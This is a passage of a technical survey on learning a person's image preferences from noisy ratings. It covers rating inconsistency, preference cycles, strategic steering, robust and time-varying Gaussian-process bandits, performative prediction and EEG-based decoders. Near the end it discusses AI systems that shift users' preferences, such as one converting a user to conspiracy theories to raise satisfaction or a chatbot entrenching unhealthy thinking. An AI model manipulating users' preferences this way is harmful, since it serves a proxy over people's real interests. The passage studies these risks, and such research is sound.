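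A surrogate that assumes independent errors would underestimate the uncertainty. After 50 scores of one image, its estimate would be 0.14 points, when the real figure is 0.46.

One likely source of correlation is memory, because Alice may recognise the image and repeat her earlier score. Another is carry-over from the previous picture. In *Love at second sight*, 16 students judged each face in a series as attractive or not. They were more likely to call a face attractive if the preceding face was attractive, and the face two places back also had an effect.

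Researchers disagree about what causes carry-over. *Face familiarity promotes stable identity recognition* reports the criticism that such effects come from response habits, such as pressing the same key again, and not from how the face looks. Its participants adjusted a bar without numbers, which makes repeated key presses an unlikely cause, and the effect remained for unfamiliar faces. A better rating control may therefore reduce carry-over without eliminating it.

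Carry-over does the most harm when the order is systematic. If the search always shows the current best image just before a challenger, every challenger gets a small boost. Shuffling the order spreads the boost over all the images. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* describes a way to measure the problem by having people rate the same images twice, either in the same order or in a different one. If order matters, their ratings will change more when the order changes.

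Some correlation between errors is harmless, such as when a good mood raises all of Alice's scores equally. The best remedies for errors tied to a particular image are to space its repeats far apart or to replace them with new images from nearby settings, which she can't remember scoring.

### Some answers are worth less than others

Alice's noise level may also change from one question to the next. How often people contradict themselves gives some idea of its size.

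*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied people choosing between two chatbot answers to questions of their own. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If each choice is right with probability a, and the errors on the two occasions are independent, the agreement rate is

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.68, which gives a = 0.8.

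In the running example, Alice would be right this often when comparing two images about 1.2 points apart. A consistent bias would also make people agree with themselves, so they may be right less often than the calculation suggests.

Agreement was 74% when people had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". By the same formula, these rates correspond to accuracies of 85% and 71%, so a "much better" judgement conveys about three times as much information as a "slightly better" one. With so few pairs, the difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11 points, though it is in the direction that every model of choice predicts.

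Other studies of generated outputs cover a wide range:

- In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person re-rated generated images of their disability community after six months. The weighted kappa was 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Part of the disagreement came from a change in the rater's sensitivity.
- *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) had experts judge spoken descriptions of film scenes. For overall quality, each expert's agreement with their own earlier ratings, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), was 0.72 for Italian and 0.80 for German. For whether a description lacked context, it was only 0.04.
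- *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) repeated three items for each of three evaluators, who gave the same label in eight of nine cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of nearly identical chatbot exchanges rated by the same person. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same exchange ("Hello" followed by a friendly greeting) ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

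Inattention is probably not the only cause, since people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people have no real preference to report about a greeting, but they still have to give a number. Alice would be in the same position if she had to choose between two streets that are equally wrong. A "no preference" button would let her avoid inventing an answer.

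None of these studies separates fatigue from other causes, but a calculation shows how fatigue could affect the estimate of a person's score. Suppose Alice scores one image 25 times with σ = 1 and, once tired, another 25 times with σ = 3. If all the errors are independent, the average of the first 25 scores has a standard error of 0.20 points. Averaging all 50 equally raises it to 0.32. Weighting each score by the inverse of its variance instead gives 0.19, so the tired scores help slightly.

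Setting such weights requires knowing when Alice's answers deteriorate, and hidden repeats are the most direct way to find out. *ScoreDial* (2026), which controls attributes such as how translucent a bar of soap looks, included 8 repeats among the 48 images shown to each rater. The plan was to exclude anyone whose repeated ratings differed by more than two points on average, and nobody exceeded that limit. The rule was too lenient to show that the raters were consistent, because someone answering at random on the five-point scale would differ by only 1.6 points on average.

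Asking Alice to confirm her choices may not catch many slips. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. The page showed only the rejected answer, so showing Alice both images side by side might help her notice a wrong click.

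### When choices go in circles

Contradictions between a person's answers about different pairs can also reveal inconsistency. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes counting how often someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which can be done in one session. But noise alone can produce a cycle. If three images are worth 6, 7 and 8 to Alice, independent errors with σ = 1 produce a cycle about 10% of the time, and if all three are equally good, 25% of the time. Only a cycle that keeps appearing when the questions are repeated is evidence that no utility f exists.

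Such a cycle need not be irrational. Suppose Alice cares about the roof, the light and the width of the street, and picks whichever image is better on at least two of them:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Roof** | A | B | C |
| **Light** | B | C | A |
| **Width** | C | A | B |

She then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A every time, without making a mistake. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) similarly built cycles among chatbot answers by letting different criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, decide different pairs. Those cycles show what could happen, but they don't come from observing people's choices.

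*How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) did observe a preference cycle. A participant comparing ways to divide a budget among three items preferred 25–50–25 to 42–32–26, 42–32–26 to 25–32–43, and 25–32–43 to 25–50–25. Most participants (69 of 76) had no cycles. Cycles may be more common with images, which differ in more ways than three-way budgets do. The community leads who rated images of disability found it hard to compare pictures that were wrong in different ways, so they gave ratings instead.

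*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) shows how to separate the part of a person's choices that a utility can explain. Let ν_AB be the strength of the preference for A over B, with a negative value if B wins. A utility fits perfectly only if

ν_AB + ν_BC + ν_CA = 0

for every three options. Suppose the strengths are 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5. Subtracting a third of the total from each leaves 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3, which correspond to utilities of 1/3, 0 and −1/3 for A, B and C. A search that assumes a utility would therefore return A and keep treating Alice's preference for C over A as an error.

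Research on dueling bandits, which learn from choices between pairs, offers targets that do not require a utility. One such target is the Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. It can exist even if the remaining options form a cycle, and it is then a sensible picture to give Alice.

Even when there is no Condorcet winner, there is always a mixture of options that no single option beats. Suppose two players each pick an image and Alice's choice decides who wins. The game is the same for both players, so by the minimax theorem each can pick at random in a way that wins at least half the time against any opponent. Dudík and colleagues named this mixture the von Neumann winner in 2015.

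For example, suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The mixture is then A with probability 1/3, B with 1/6 and C with 1/2. Against A it wins with probability

(1/3)(0.5) + (1/6)(0.2) + (1/2)(0.6) = 0.5,

and the results against B and C are the same. A mixture makes sense for a music service that plays many songs, but Alice wants one picture and would probably prefer to see all three and keep whichever she likes that day.

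Finding these targets takes many comparisons. Kayal and colleagues point out that dueling-bandit methods without further structure typically work only for a small number of options. Alice could use one on a shortlist of four, but comparing each of the six pairs eight times would take 48 questions, almost her whole budget. To allow for cyclic preferences over the full slider space, she would need a surrogate model defined on pairs of settings, like the one in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*.

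### Answers meant to steer

Alice might also give a score she doesn't believe. If the search keeps showing sunny streets, she may rate one of them 1 instead of 4 to make the search try something else.

Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020), in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, tested whether people do this. Their 21 participants helped a GP-UCB search find the highest point of a curve. The screen showed them the curve, along with the surrogate's current estimate and uncertainty. At each step the search chose a position, and the participant reported the height of the curve there. Participants could easily answer honestly because they could see the curve.

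Many answers were far from honest, and the average departure from the curve was about 20% of the display's height. Yet the algorithm found high points sooner with these answers than with accurate ones. A truthful report of a minor peak early in the search could draw the algorithm to it, and participants could prevent this by reporting a different height. Moderate exaggeration seemed to work better than none or a lot. People familiar with Gaussian processes improved faster but didn't end up significantly higher.

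The participants could steer well because they could see both the target and the surrogate. In a small pilot that didn't show the surrogate, participants were much less able to steer. Alice sees neither the surrogate nor her own utility curve, so she would have to guess how the search will respond.

In the earlier example with one slider, suppose she gives the image at setting 0.8 a 10 instead of a 6, to signal that the light is finally right. The upper-confidence-bound rule with √β = 1 then moves to about 0.85 instead of 0.6. If the light improves in that direction, the exaggeration has helped. But the surrogate now predicts a utility of 9.0 at 0.8, and the search may ask several questions around that setting before sincere scores lower the estimate.

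Signs that Alice is using scores to steer the search include scores that jump to the ends of the scale and the same image getting a different score later in the search. Asking her to choose between images limits exaggeration because a choice has no magnitude, but she can still pick a worse image because it has the right roof. It may be better to give her a separate control for requests such as "more like this, but darker", so she can use the scores to judge the image.

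### The winner looks better than it is

Even if Alice satisfied every assumption, the best score in a session would be misleading. Suppose she scores 20 images that are all worth exactly 7. The highest of 20 independent normal errors averages

∫ x·20·φ(x)·Φ(x)¹⁹ dx ≈ 1.87

standard deviations. With σ = 1, the top image therefore gets a score of about 8.9 and looks nearly two points better than it is. Among 50 equal images, the expected excess is 2.25 points. No single score is biased, but choosing the highest one favours images with lucky errors.

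Real differences between the images reduce the effect but don't remove it. If the utilities have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the highest of 20 scores averages 9.2, but the image that received it has a true utility of only 8.3 on average.

Wu measured a similar effect in reward models trained on deliberately damaged data. Reversing half of the preference labels at random left the reward model with no useful information about quality. Wu then used this model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The winning score rose with the number of answers available, but an undamaged reward model scored the chosen answers no higher than answers picked at random. A chart of the best score so far would therefore have risen steadily even though the answers were not improving.

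Alice's simplest fix is to score the winner again and ignore the score that made it win. Selection doesn't bias the new score, provided she doesn't remember the old one. A surrogate also corrects for some of the luck by pulling high scores towards its predictions, but only if its noise level is right.

### What robust methods recover, and what they cost

Some variants of Gaussian process search have guarantees that survive errors of the wrong kind. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, analyse scores with a fixed bias of at most B. They show that the usual confidence bounds fail, and widen them by choosing the setting with the largest

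m(z) + (√β + B√t/σ)·s(z)

at question t, where σ is the noise level that the surrogate assumes. With B = 0.5 and σ = 1, the extra term reaches 3.5 standard deviations by question 50, so the search explores far more than it otherwise would.

The bias adds a term of order B·T·√γ_T to the cumulative regret, where γ_T is the maximum information gain, so the average regret per question no longer tends to zero. For Alice's 50 questions, γ_T is between 2.65, if the surrogate treats all images as alike, and 40, if it treats them all as unrelated. With B = 0.5, the penalty is about 0.8 to 3.2 points per question, before unknown constants. Bogunovic and Krause prove that no method can avoid a penalty of order B·T.

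The widened bounds require the designer to know B, which is unrealistic when the feedback comes from a person. A second algorithm has a guarantee of the same order without requiring B. It works in phases that double in length, showing Alice the images about which the surrogate is most uncertain and discarding clearly inferior images after each phase. It may discard the best image, but it keeps one nearly as good. The drawback is that Alice answers questions about uncertain images instead of promising ones.

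Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, reduce the penalty to order B·T, apart from logarithmic factors. Their algorithm divides the search space into regions and fits a separate model to each, so errors in one region can't distort predictions in another. If Alice overrates sunny streets, for example, that doesn't affect the estimates for rainy ones. The result needs extra assumptions about the kernel, and the penalty still doesn't shrink with more answers.

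A different theory suits occasional large errors, such as wrong clicks or a few exaggerated scores. It lets an adversary change any scores, as long as the sizes of the changes add up to at most C. Three scores that are each off by 5 points give C = 15. The first algorithm for this problem, in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020), had a penalty of order C·√(T·γ_T). *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, 2022) reduced it to C·γ_T^(3/2) for problems with a small information gain.

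The newer algorithm shows a few settings many times each and averages their scores, so the adversary must use more of C to hide an image's true value. In a simulated robot task, two kinds of attack badly reduced the performance of ordinary GP-UCB but had little effect on this algorithm.

Alice may not benefit from this improvement. The newer penalty is smaller only if γ_T is below √T, which is about 7 for 50 questions. With eight sliders and a length-scale of 0.3, most settings are nearly unrelated and γ_T is close to 40. The algorithm also requires the value of C in advance. The repeated questions are wasted if her answers are sound, and if she makes the same error every time she sees an image, each repeat adds to C.

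All these guarantees still assume a single utility and independent random errors, so they don't help with cyclic preferences or correlated noise. They also treat every false score as an attack, so a search designed to resist corruption would have resisted the false answers Colella's participants gave, even though those answers helped find the peak.

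## When the preference changes during the search

Robust methods allow for wrong answers, but they assume that Alice's utility stays the same for all 50 questions. She may want something different by the end.

### Changes in utility and changes in scale

Alice's utility changes when she remembers that her street was always wet, but her rating scale can change even if her utility doesn't. Suppose the images improve from a utility of 6 to 8 during the session, while Alice becomes two points stricter as she learns what the generator can do. She then gives every image a 6, and a surrogate fitted to these scores without correcting for the shift predicts the same utility for the early images and the much better later ones.

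The search itself can cause either change. She may become stricter after a run of excellent pictures, and forty pictures of cobbled streets may lead her to believe that her own street had cobbles.

Comparisons protect the search against changes in her rating scale, because extra strictness, like a good mood, affects both options and cancels out. If only her scale has changed, her choices at questions 5 and 45 still describe the same utility, so the surrogate can combine them. But if she chose sunshine over rain at question 5 and would now choose rain, the old choice is out of date. Comparisons don't protect against such changes in her utility, whether or not the search caused them.

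If the feedback is a score, a system can try to correct for the user's scale. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) describes a system that summarises product reviews and learns from numerical feedback, after subtracting a baseline calculated from the user's earlier scores. If Alice's average so far is 6, an 8 counts as +2. However, the baseline also rises when the outputs really improve. Once her average has reached 8, another 8 counts as 0, which is less than the +1 she gave with a 7 when her average was 6. To distinguish stricter scoring from better images, the search would have to show her an old image again.

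### A utility that never stops moving

Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, model a utility that changes a little after every question:

f_{t+1} = √(1 − ε)·f_t + √ε·g_{t+1}.

Here f_t is the utility at question t, and g_{t+1} is a fresh random function from the same Gaussian process. ε now stands for the fraction of the utility's variance that is renewed at each question, rather than the error in a score. The utility never changes if ε = 0 and is completely new at every question if ε = 1. The square roots keep the variance constant. The correlation between utilities j questions apart is (1 − ε)^(j/2).

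Regret now measures how far each image falls short of the best one available at that moment. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that, for smooth kernels, every method has an expected cumulative regret of at least order Tε. If ε is fixed, the average regret per question therefore can't tend to zero.

This holds even if the search observes the whole utility function after every question:

1. The search knows f_t exactly but can't predict g_{t+1}, which averages zero everywhere. Its best choice for the next question is therefore the peak of f_t.
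2. At that peak the old utility is flat, but the new component almost always has a slope, with a size proportional to √ε.
3. The new peak is therefore a short distance away, also proportional to √ε.
4. The lost utility is roughly the slope times the distance, so it is proportional to ε. The same loss occurs at every question.

This unavoidable loss is small for Alice. With eight sliders, a prior standard deviation of 2 points, a peak 4 points above the prior mean, and typical slopes and curvatures for a squared exponential kernel, the loss is about 4ε points per question. That is 0.04 points at ε = 0.01 and 0.2 at ε = 0.05. Her bigger problem is that the search never observes the whole function and has only noisy answers that are going out of date.

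### Resetting and gradual forgetting

Bogunovic and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to run an ordinary GP-UCB search but discard all the answers every N questions and start again. The other keeps every answer but gives it less influence as it ages. The model multiplies the covariance between an old answer and the current utility by

(1 − ε)^(age/2),

and reduces the covariance between any two answers in the same way, according to the time between them. An answer that is 50 questions old keeps a weight of 0.78 if ε = 0.01 and 0.28 if ε = 0.05.

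Suppose the prior mean is 5, the prior standard deviation is 2 and σ = 1, and Alice gives a picture a 9. Immediately afterwards, the model predicts a utility of 8.2 ± 0.9. Fifty questions later, with no further evidence, it predicts 7.5 ± 1.4 at ε = 0.01 and 5.9 ± 1.9 at ε = 0.05. The prediction moves back towards the prior mean, and the growing uncertainty is a reason to show her the picture again.

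The search must forget old scores fast enough to avoid relying on stale data, but slowly enough to keep sufficient data. Suppose Alice has scored the same picture 50 times in a row, and the search must predict its utility to her at the next question. The table gives the typical error of that prediction in points.

| Scores used | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest score only | 1.02 | 1.10 |
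| Average of the latest 4 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Average of the latest 9 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Average of all 50 | 0.81 | 1.51 |
| All 50, with gradual forgetting | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Without drift, averaging all 50 scores would give an error of only 0.14, but at ε = 0.05 averaging them all is worse than using the latest score alone. The best plain average uses nine scores at ε = 0.01 and four at ε = 0.05, but gradual forgetting does slightly better in both cases.

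Those figures are for one picture, while Alice's search has to learn about eight sliders. Nine comparisons provide at most nine of the 27 bits it needs. If the search reset after every nine comparisons, it would never learn enough to find a good setting, but if it never reset, it would partly follow preferences she no longer has.

In simulations with two sliders, gradual forgetting had lower regret than resetting at all three drift rates tested, partly because the resetting method did badly just after each reset. Bogunovic and colleagues also tested the methods on finding the warmest of 46 temperature sensors every ten minutes. Ordinary GP-UCB did well at first but ended up barely better than choosing at random. In their shorter task, with 84 traffic measurements per day, ordinary GP-UCB kept up with gradual forgetting on a few of the days. Alice's 50 questions are fewer still, so ordinary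 GP-UCB may be good enough if her utility changes slowly.

Gradual forgetting requires a value for ε. For the temperature sensors, the researchers estimated it from three days of earlier measurements, but Alice has no comparable data. In their simulations, overestimating ε increased the regret slowly, whereas underestimating it by a lot was much more harmful, so a designer who has to guess should choose a high value.

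Alice's utility may also change while she is away. Imamura, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2020), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Non-Constant Evaluation Time*, therefore measure an answer's age by elapsed time rather than by the number of questions asked since. If ε = 0.05 and Alice takes a break for the time it takes to answer 20 questions, all her earlier answers lose 40% of their weight.

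### Sharper bounds, and when regret can still vanish

For the squared exponential kernel, Bogunovic and colleagues bounded the average regret by a multiple of ε^(1/8) for resetting and ε^(1/6) for gradual forgetting, ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming a long enough session. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (Mandl and Kekkonen, August 2026) improved the rate for gradual forgetting to ε^(1/4). To halve the bound, the drift now has to be 16 times slower instead of 64 times. The new bound is still far from the lower bound, which halves when ε halves.

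Mandl and Kekkonen also show that the exploration parameter β can stay constant, whereas it grows over time in the usual GP-UCB theorems. Old answers lose their influence, so the model can't become permanently overconfident. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the best β rose from about 2.1 at ε = 0.1 to 6.4 at ε = 0.001. Exploration is more valuable when the utility changes slowly, because the information it provides stays accurate for longer. Their theorem assumes a known, fixed ε.

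The average regret can still tend to zero if the utility eventually settles down. Zhou and Shroff (2021), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, assume that all the changes over T questions add up to at most P_T, measured in a way that depends on the kernel. The utility can change gradually or all at once. If the designer knows P_T and sets the reset interval accordingly, the cumulative regret is at most of order

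γ_T^(7/8)·(1 + P_T)^(1/4)·T^(3/4),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where γ_T is the maximum information gain. If γ_T grows slowly, the average regret tends to zero as long as P_T grows sufficiently more slowly than T.

Suppose Alice changes her mind about the weather once and is sure from then on. P_T then stays constant, and the bound on her average regret falls roughly as T^(−1/4). Halving the bound takes 16 times as many questions, such as 800 instead of 50. If the designer doesn't know P_T, the factor (1 + P_T)^(1/4) becomes 1 + P_T, so the bound is useful only when preferences change much less.

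Other papers show how much existing methods could still improve. Cai (2024), in *Lower Bounds for Time-Varying Kernelized Bandits*, proved limits on how well any algorithm can perform. An existing guarantee comes close to these limits if one measures each change by the largest difference it makes to any option. *Near-Optimal Algorithm for Non-Stationary Kernelized Bandits* (2024) shows that an existing algorithm is nearly optimal for the squared exponential kernel. For searches over a finite list of options, *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) gives a lower bound on how much performance an algorithm must lose when it adapts to an unknown amount of change.

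### Shifting standards in recorded feedback

None of these theorems was tested on people's changing preferences. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) analysed feedback from 50 people who had each watched computer-controlled agents learn to play bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. They continually rated the agent's behaviour from −1 to 1 as they watched, for five minutes in bowling and ten in each of the other games.

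Ji and Chen suspected that people's standards rise as an agent improves. Someone might reward an agent for exploring early on, but later expect it to head for the treasure. The researchers looked for nearly identical clips from different times in the session and found that their ratings often differed widely. The pattern was less clear in bowling.

Random errors would also give similar clips different ratings, so these differences don't prove that standards changed. A better test is whether the difference grows with the time between the clips. If Alice scores the same picture twice with σ = 1 and no drift, the scores typically differ by 1.4 points, however many questions separate them. With drift at ε = 0.05, they typically differ by 1.5 points after one question and 2.8 after 50.

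Ji and Chen's method provides better evidence. It turns ten consecutive ratings, covering about five seconds, into 45 comparisons, on the assumption that a person's standard hardly changes in that time. Differences of less than 5% of the rating range count as ties. A reward model learns from these comparisons and continues to train the agent after the person has left.

With feedback from the 15 people with the highest cognitive test scores, this method trained better agents in all three games than a model that predicted the ratings directly. Drawing comparisons from the whole session instead of the short windows made the agents worse. Drifting standards would explain this, since purely random errors would affect distant pairs as much as close ones. With feedback from all 50 people, however, the method did slightly worse than direct prediction in the treasure hunt.

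The results can't show whether the evaluators' utility changed or only their scale, because comparing nearby ratings helps in both cases. If Alice has only become stricter, her early choices are still valid, but if she now wants something else, the search should discard them.

### Preferences that switch suddenly

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that remember what a user likes. The researchers assumed that the user's preferences switch suddenly at most K times over T tasks and stay fixed between switches. An assistant can ask a question before it acts, receive a correction afterwards, or both.

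Suppose an assistant remembers that a user likes Coke. It doesn't ask again because it already has a preference stored, so it keeps bringing Coke after the user switches to Sprite. Liang and colleagues prove that without corrections after acting, the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. If the user corrects the first mistake after each switch and the assistant updates its memory, the number of mistakes is at most proportional to the number of switches, K.

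The test used simulated users whose preferences changed partway through. Language models played the users, except that fixed rules judged the purchases in the shopping tasks. The table shows how often each assistant chose correctly after it had a chance to adapt to the change.

| Assistant | Household robot tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Memory, with questions before acting | 35.7% | 56.0% |
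| Memory, with corrections after acting | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Memory, with both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the robot tasks, the assistant that could only ask questions did worse than one with no memory, because it relied on outdated notes. Its memory still helped in the shopping tasks.

The proof assumes that a correction reveals the right action, but Alice's feedback is noisy. If σ = 1 and her underlying score for her favourite picture suddenly drops by 2 points, the search needs about three new scores of that picture to detect the change with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing a real drop. It needs about 11 to detect a drop of 1 point.

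Alice reacts to every image, but her reactions may not reveal that her preference has switched from sunshine to rain. If the surrogate predicts with high confidence that she prefers sunshine, the search may show her only sunny streets, so she can't choose rain. An evolution strategy whose step size has shrunk may have the same problem. Occasionally showing an image from a region that the search has abandoned would give her a chance to correct it.

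Roy and colleagues also used simulated feedback to test how well PREFER adapts. In a separate study, people preferred summaries written for a particular scenario to generic ones in 69.9% of comparisons, but that study didn't test whether the system could follow a change in preference.

### When the search causes the change

So far, Alice's preferences have changed for reasons unrelated to the images. But seeing dozens of similar pictures could change how she reacts to them.

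Alice's preference may change through habituation. Suppose each sunny street makes the next one 0.2 points less appealing to her, and the effect wears off while she looks at something else. The search finds a sunny street worth 9 and shows her ten close variants. By then the appeal of sunny streets has dropped to 7, so a rainy street worth 8 wins. The search moves to rainy streets until she tires of those too, then returns to sunny ones. Gradual forgetting could make this worse, because it discards the evidence that she liked the sunny street more when it was fresh.

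Contrast with the previous picture may also change a rating. A picture worth 7 may look poor after one worth 9 and good after one worth 4. The opposite can also happen, as it did in the face study described earlier. Choosing between two pictures shown together reduces the problem, because the previous picture is likely to affect both in a similar way.

Exposure can also create a preference. Alice's memory of the street is incomplete, and the generator fills the gaps with plausible details. If the search happens to start with cobbled streets, she may come to remember cobbles and choose them from then on. If it had started with asphalt, she might have ended up with a different picture and been equally satisfied.

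The theorem of Bogunovic and colleagues assumes that each new component g_{t+1} is independent of the images shown, so it doesn't cover these effects. Under that assumption, the choice of image affects what the search learns about Alice's preference without changing the preference itself. If the images do influence her, the next utility depends on z_t as well as f_t, and the formulas for the predicted mean and uncertainty are wrong because they leave out the effect of the image.

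Zhou and Shroff's model doesn't specify why the utility changes, but if the search itself changed it, their measure of regret would miss part of the harm. The measure compares each image with the best one for the utility Alice has at that moment. A search that led her to prefer cobbles and then showed her the cobbled street she liked best would incur no regret at the end, even if she had started out wanting an accurate picture of an asphalt street.

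### A stable result need not be the best

Performative prediction is the study of models that influence what they predict, such as election forecasts that affect turnout. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the conditions it creates. It is performatively optimal if it does at least as well under the conditions it creates as any other model would under its own. *Performative Prediction* (2020) showed that neither property implies the other.

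Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a problem in which the only stable point is the worst one. In Alice's terms, let w be the warmth of the light, from −2 to 2, and let p be her current taste for warmth. Her utility is

5 + p·w − w²/2,

so the best warmth for a given taste is w = p. Suppose also that after she has looked at pictures of warmth w for a while, her taste settles at p = 0.75·w. A search that always follows her current taste then behaves as follows:

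1. Alice is used to w = 2, so p = 1.5 and her utility is 6.
2. The search finds that w = 1.5 suits this taste better and raises her utility to 6.13.
3. She gets used to the new warmth, p falls to 1.125, and the same picture is now worth only 5.56. The search moves to w = 1.125, which raises her utility to 5.63.
4. This continues until w and p are both close to zero and her utility is close to 5.

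Each adjustment is an improvement by her taste at the time, but she ends up one point worse off than if the search had stayed at w = 2. Once her taste has settled, she values a warmth of w at 5 + w²/4, so the stable point, w = 0, has the lowest value in the range.

This depends on the pictures strongly influencing Alice's taste. If her taste moved less than half of the way towards what she saw, w = 0 would be the best point as well as the stable one. Miller and colleagues also cite a general result that stable and optimal points lie close together when the influence is weak enough. There is no evidence that 50 pictures would move Alice's taste anything like three quarters of the way, so the example shows only that this is possible.

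A search may also never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example with an optimal point but no stable one. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes reasons to aim for stability anyway, including that it is easier to verify than optimality. Alice can say whether she would change anything about the current picture, but not how much she would like a different one after getting used to it.

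A derivative-free search could find the optimal point by waiting for Alice's taste to adjust to each setting before evaluating it. If the adjustment took ten pictures per setting, 50 pictures would cover only five settings. Miller and colleagues propose first estimating how people respond and then optimising with that estimate, which needs far less data if the response has a simple form. Both approaches assume that the adjusted taste depends only on the current setting. If Alice's taste also depends on the order in which she saw the pictures, the same setting can have several long-run values.

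### Whose preference counts

These calculations assume that Alice's final taste is the right one for judging the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They model a person whose way of evaluating outcomes can change in response to an AI system's actions, so the person may value the same outcome differently before and after the change.

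In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises his total satisfaction, scoring each step by the values he holds at that step, it will convert him whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps. If it scores every step by his original values, it should never show him a conspiracy theory.

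Holding on to someone's initial preferences can also go wrong. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he values, it will keep him one. A therapy chatbot might likewise learn a client's preferences while the client still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. By continuing to satisfy those preferences, it could prevent the client from questioning them.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI system should serve. Each either encouraged undesirable influence in some cases or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable action. Mathematics can't settle which preferences to serve, because the same formal model can describe both an influence that seems harmful and one that seems desirable. For example, the numbers could be identical if Bob were instead learning to enjoy a difficult kind of music, a change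 many people would approve of.

A search that chooses each image only for how informative it is, with no model of how Alice might change, can't plan to make her easier to please, but it may do so by accident. Suppose an accurate picture is worth 9 points to her at the start and a prettier, less accurate one is worth 5. By question 50, she values the accurate picture at 6 and the pretty one at 9. If the search returns the pretty picture, the loss is zero measured by her final utility and 4 points measured by her initial utility.

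Alice asked for the street where she grew up, which is a reason to favour her initial preference. If she had wanted something attractive for the wall, there would be more reason to favour her final one. But even for the street, her initial preference isn't always right. When she remembers the rain at question 30, she corrects a mistake about what she wanted. Her clicks could look the same when seeing the pictures leads her to believe, mistakenly, that there were cobbles.

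## Checking that the result is what the person wants

The clicks that guided Alice's search can't also show that it succeeded, because they would look much the same whether she had recovered her street or only convinced herself that it had cobbles. The search may have increased the decoder's output, Alice's reaction to the images, or how well the images fit the preference she would endorse if she had time to think and knew the relevant facts. She cares about the last of these, but a search that uses her gaze or EEG receives only the decoder's output. Clicks need no decoder, but they still record her quick reactions rather than the preference she would endorse.

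The decoder's output can greatly overstate how much Alice benefits. Suppose that the output has a correlation of 0.6 with her reaction, that her reaction has a correlation of 0.6 with her endorsed preference, that the two kinds of error are unrelated, and that everything is normally distributed. The system shows her 50 random images and keeps the one with the highest decoder output. On average, that image is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean in decoder output, 1.35 in reaction and 0.81 in endorsed preference, so a chart of the decoder's output would show almost three times as much progress as she made. If her utilities have a standard deviation of 2 points, she gains 1.6 points, compared with 4.5 if the system could select by her utility directly.

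### Scores that rise without the preference

All three quantities rise in that example, but one can also rise without the others. Leiva, Traver and colleagues (2024) warn in *Modeling User Preferences via Brain-Computer Interfacing* that stretches of EEG recorded close together in time resemble one another, which can make a decoder look better than it is. Suppose Alice's calibration session showed the best pictures last. The decoder may then learn to detect slow changes in the signal, such as those caused by tiredness or drying electrode gel. During the search, its output would rise from round to round even if her response to the pictures stayed the same.

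Her reaction can also increase without the image getting closer to what she wants. Li and colleagues acknowledge that different images can evoke similar EEG responses, and compare them to metamers, which are physically different stimuli that produce the same internal response. In their simulations of MindPilot, responses to random images had a similarity of about 0.5 to the target response for seven of the ten simulated brains, which left plenty of room for improvement. But for two others, the similarity was already 0.85 and 0.88. The similarity of two EEG responses also had a correlation of only 0.23 with the similarity of the images, so it explained about 5% of the variation in image similarity. A search could therefore match the target response closely with a picture of something else.

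Attention has the same weakness. Leiva and colleagues point out that people may attend to something because it is conspicuous or outrageous, without being interested in it, just as Alice might smile at a car parked on a roof.

### Do brain responses reveal hidden preferences?

Some researchers think a person's brain response may be a better guide than their answer when the two disagree. The main evidence comes from *Contradicted by the Brain* (Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo, 2022). The researchers showed 31 people 240 computer-generated faces, two per second, and asked them to count the ones they found attractive. After every 60 faces, participants selected the attractive ones from thumbnails. Each face appeared six times over the session and received a grade from 0 to 3, depending on how often the participant had selected it.

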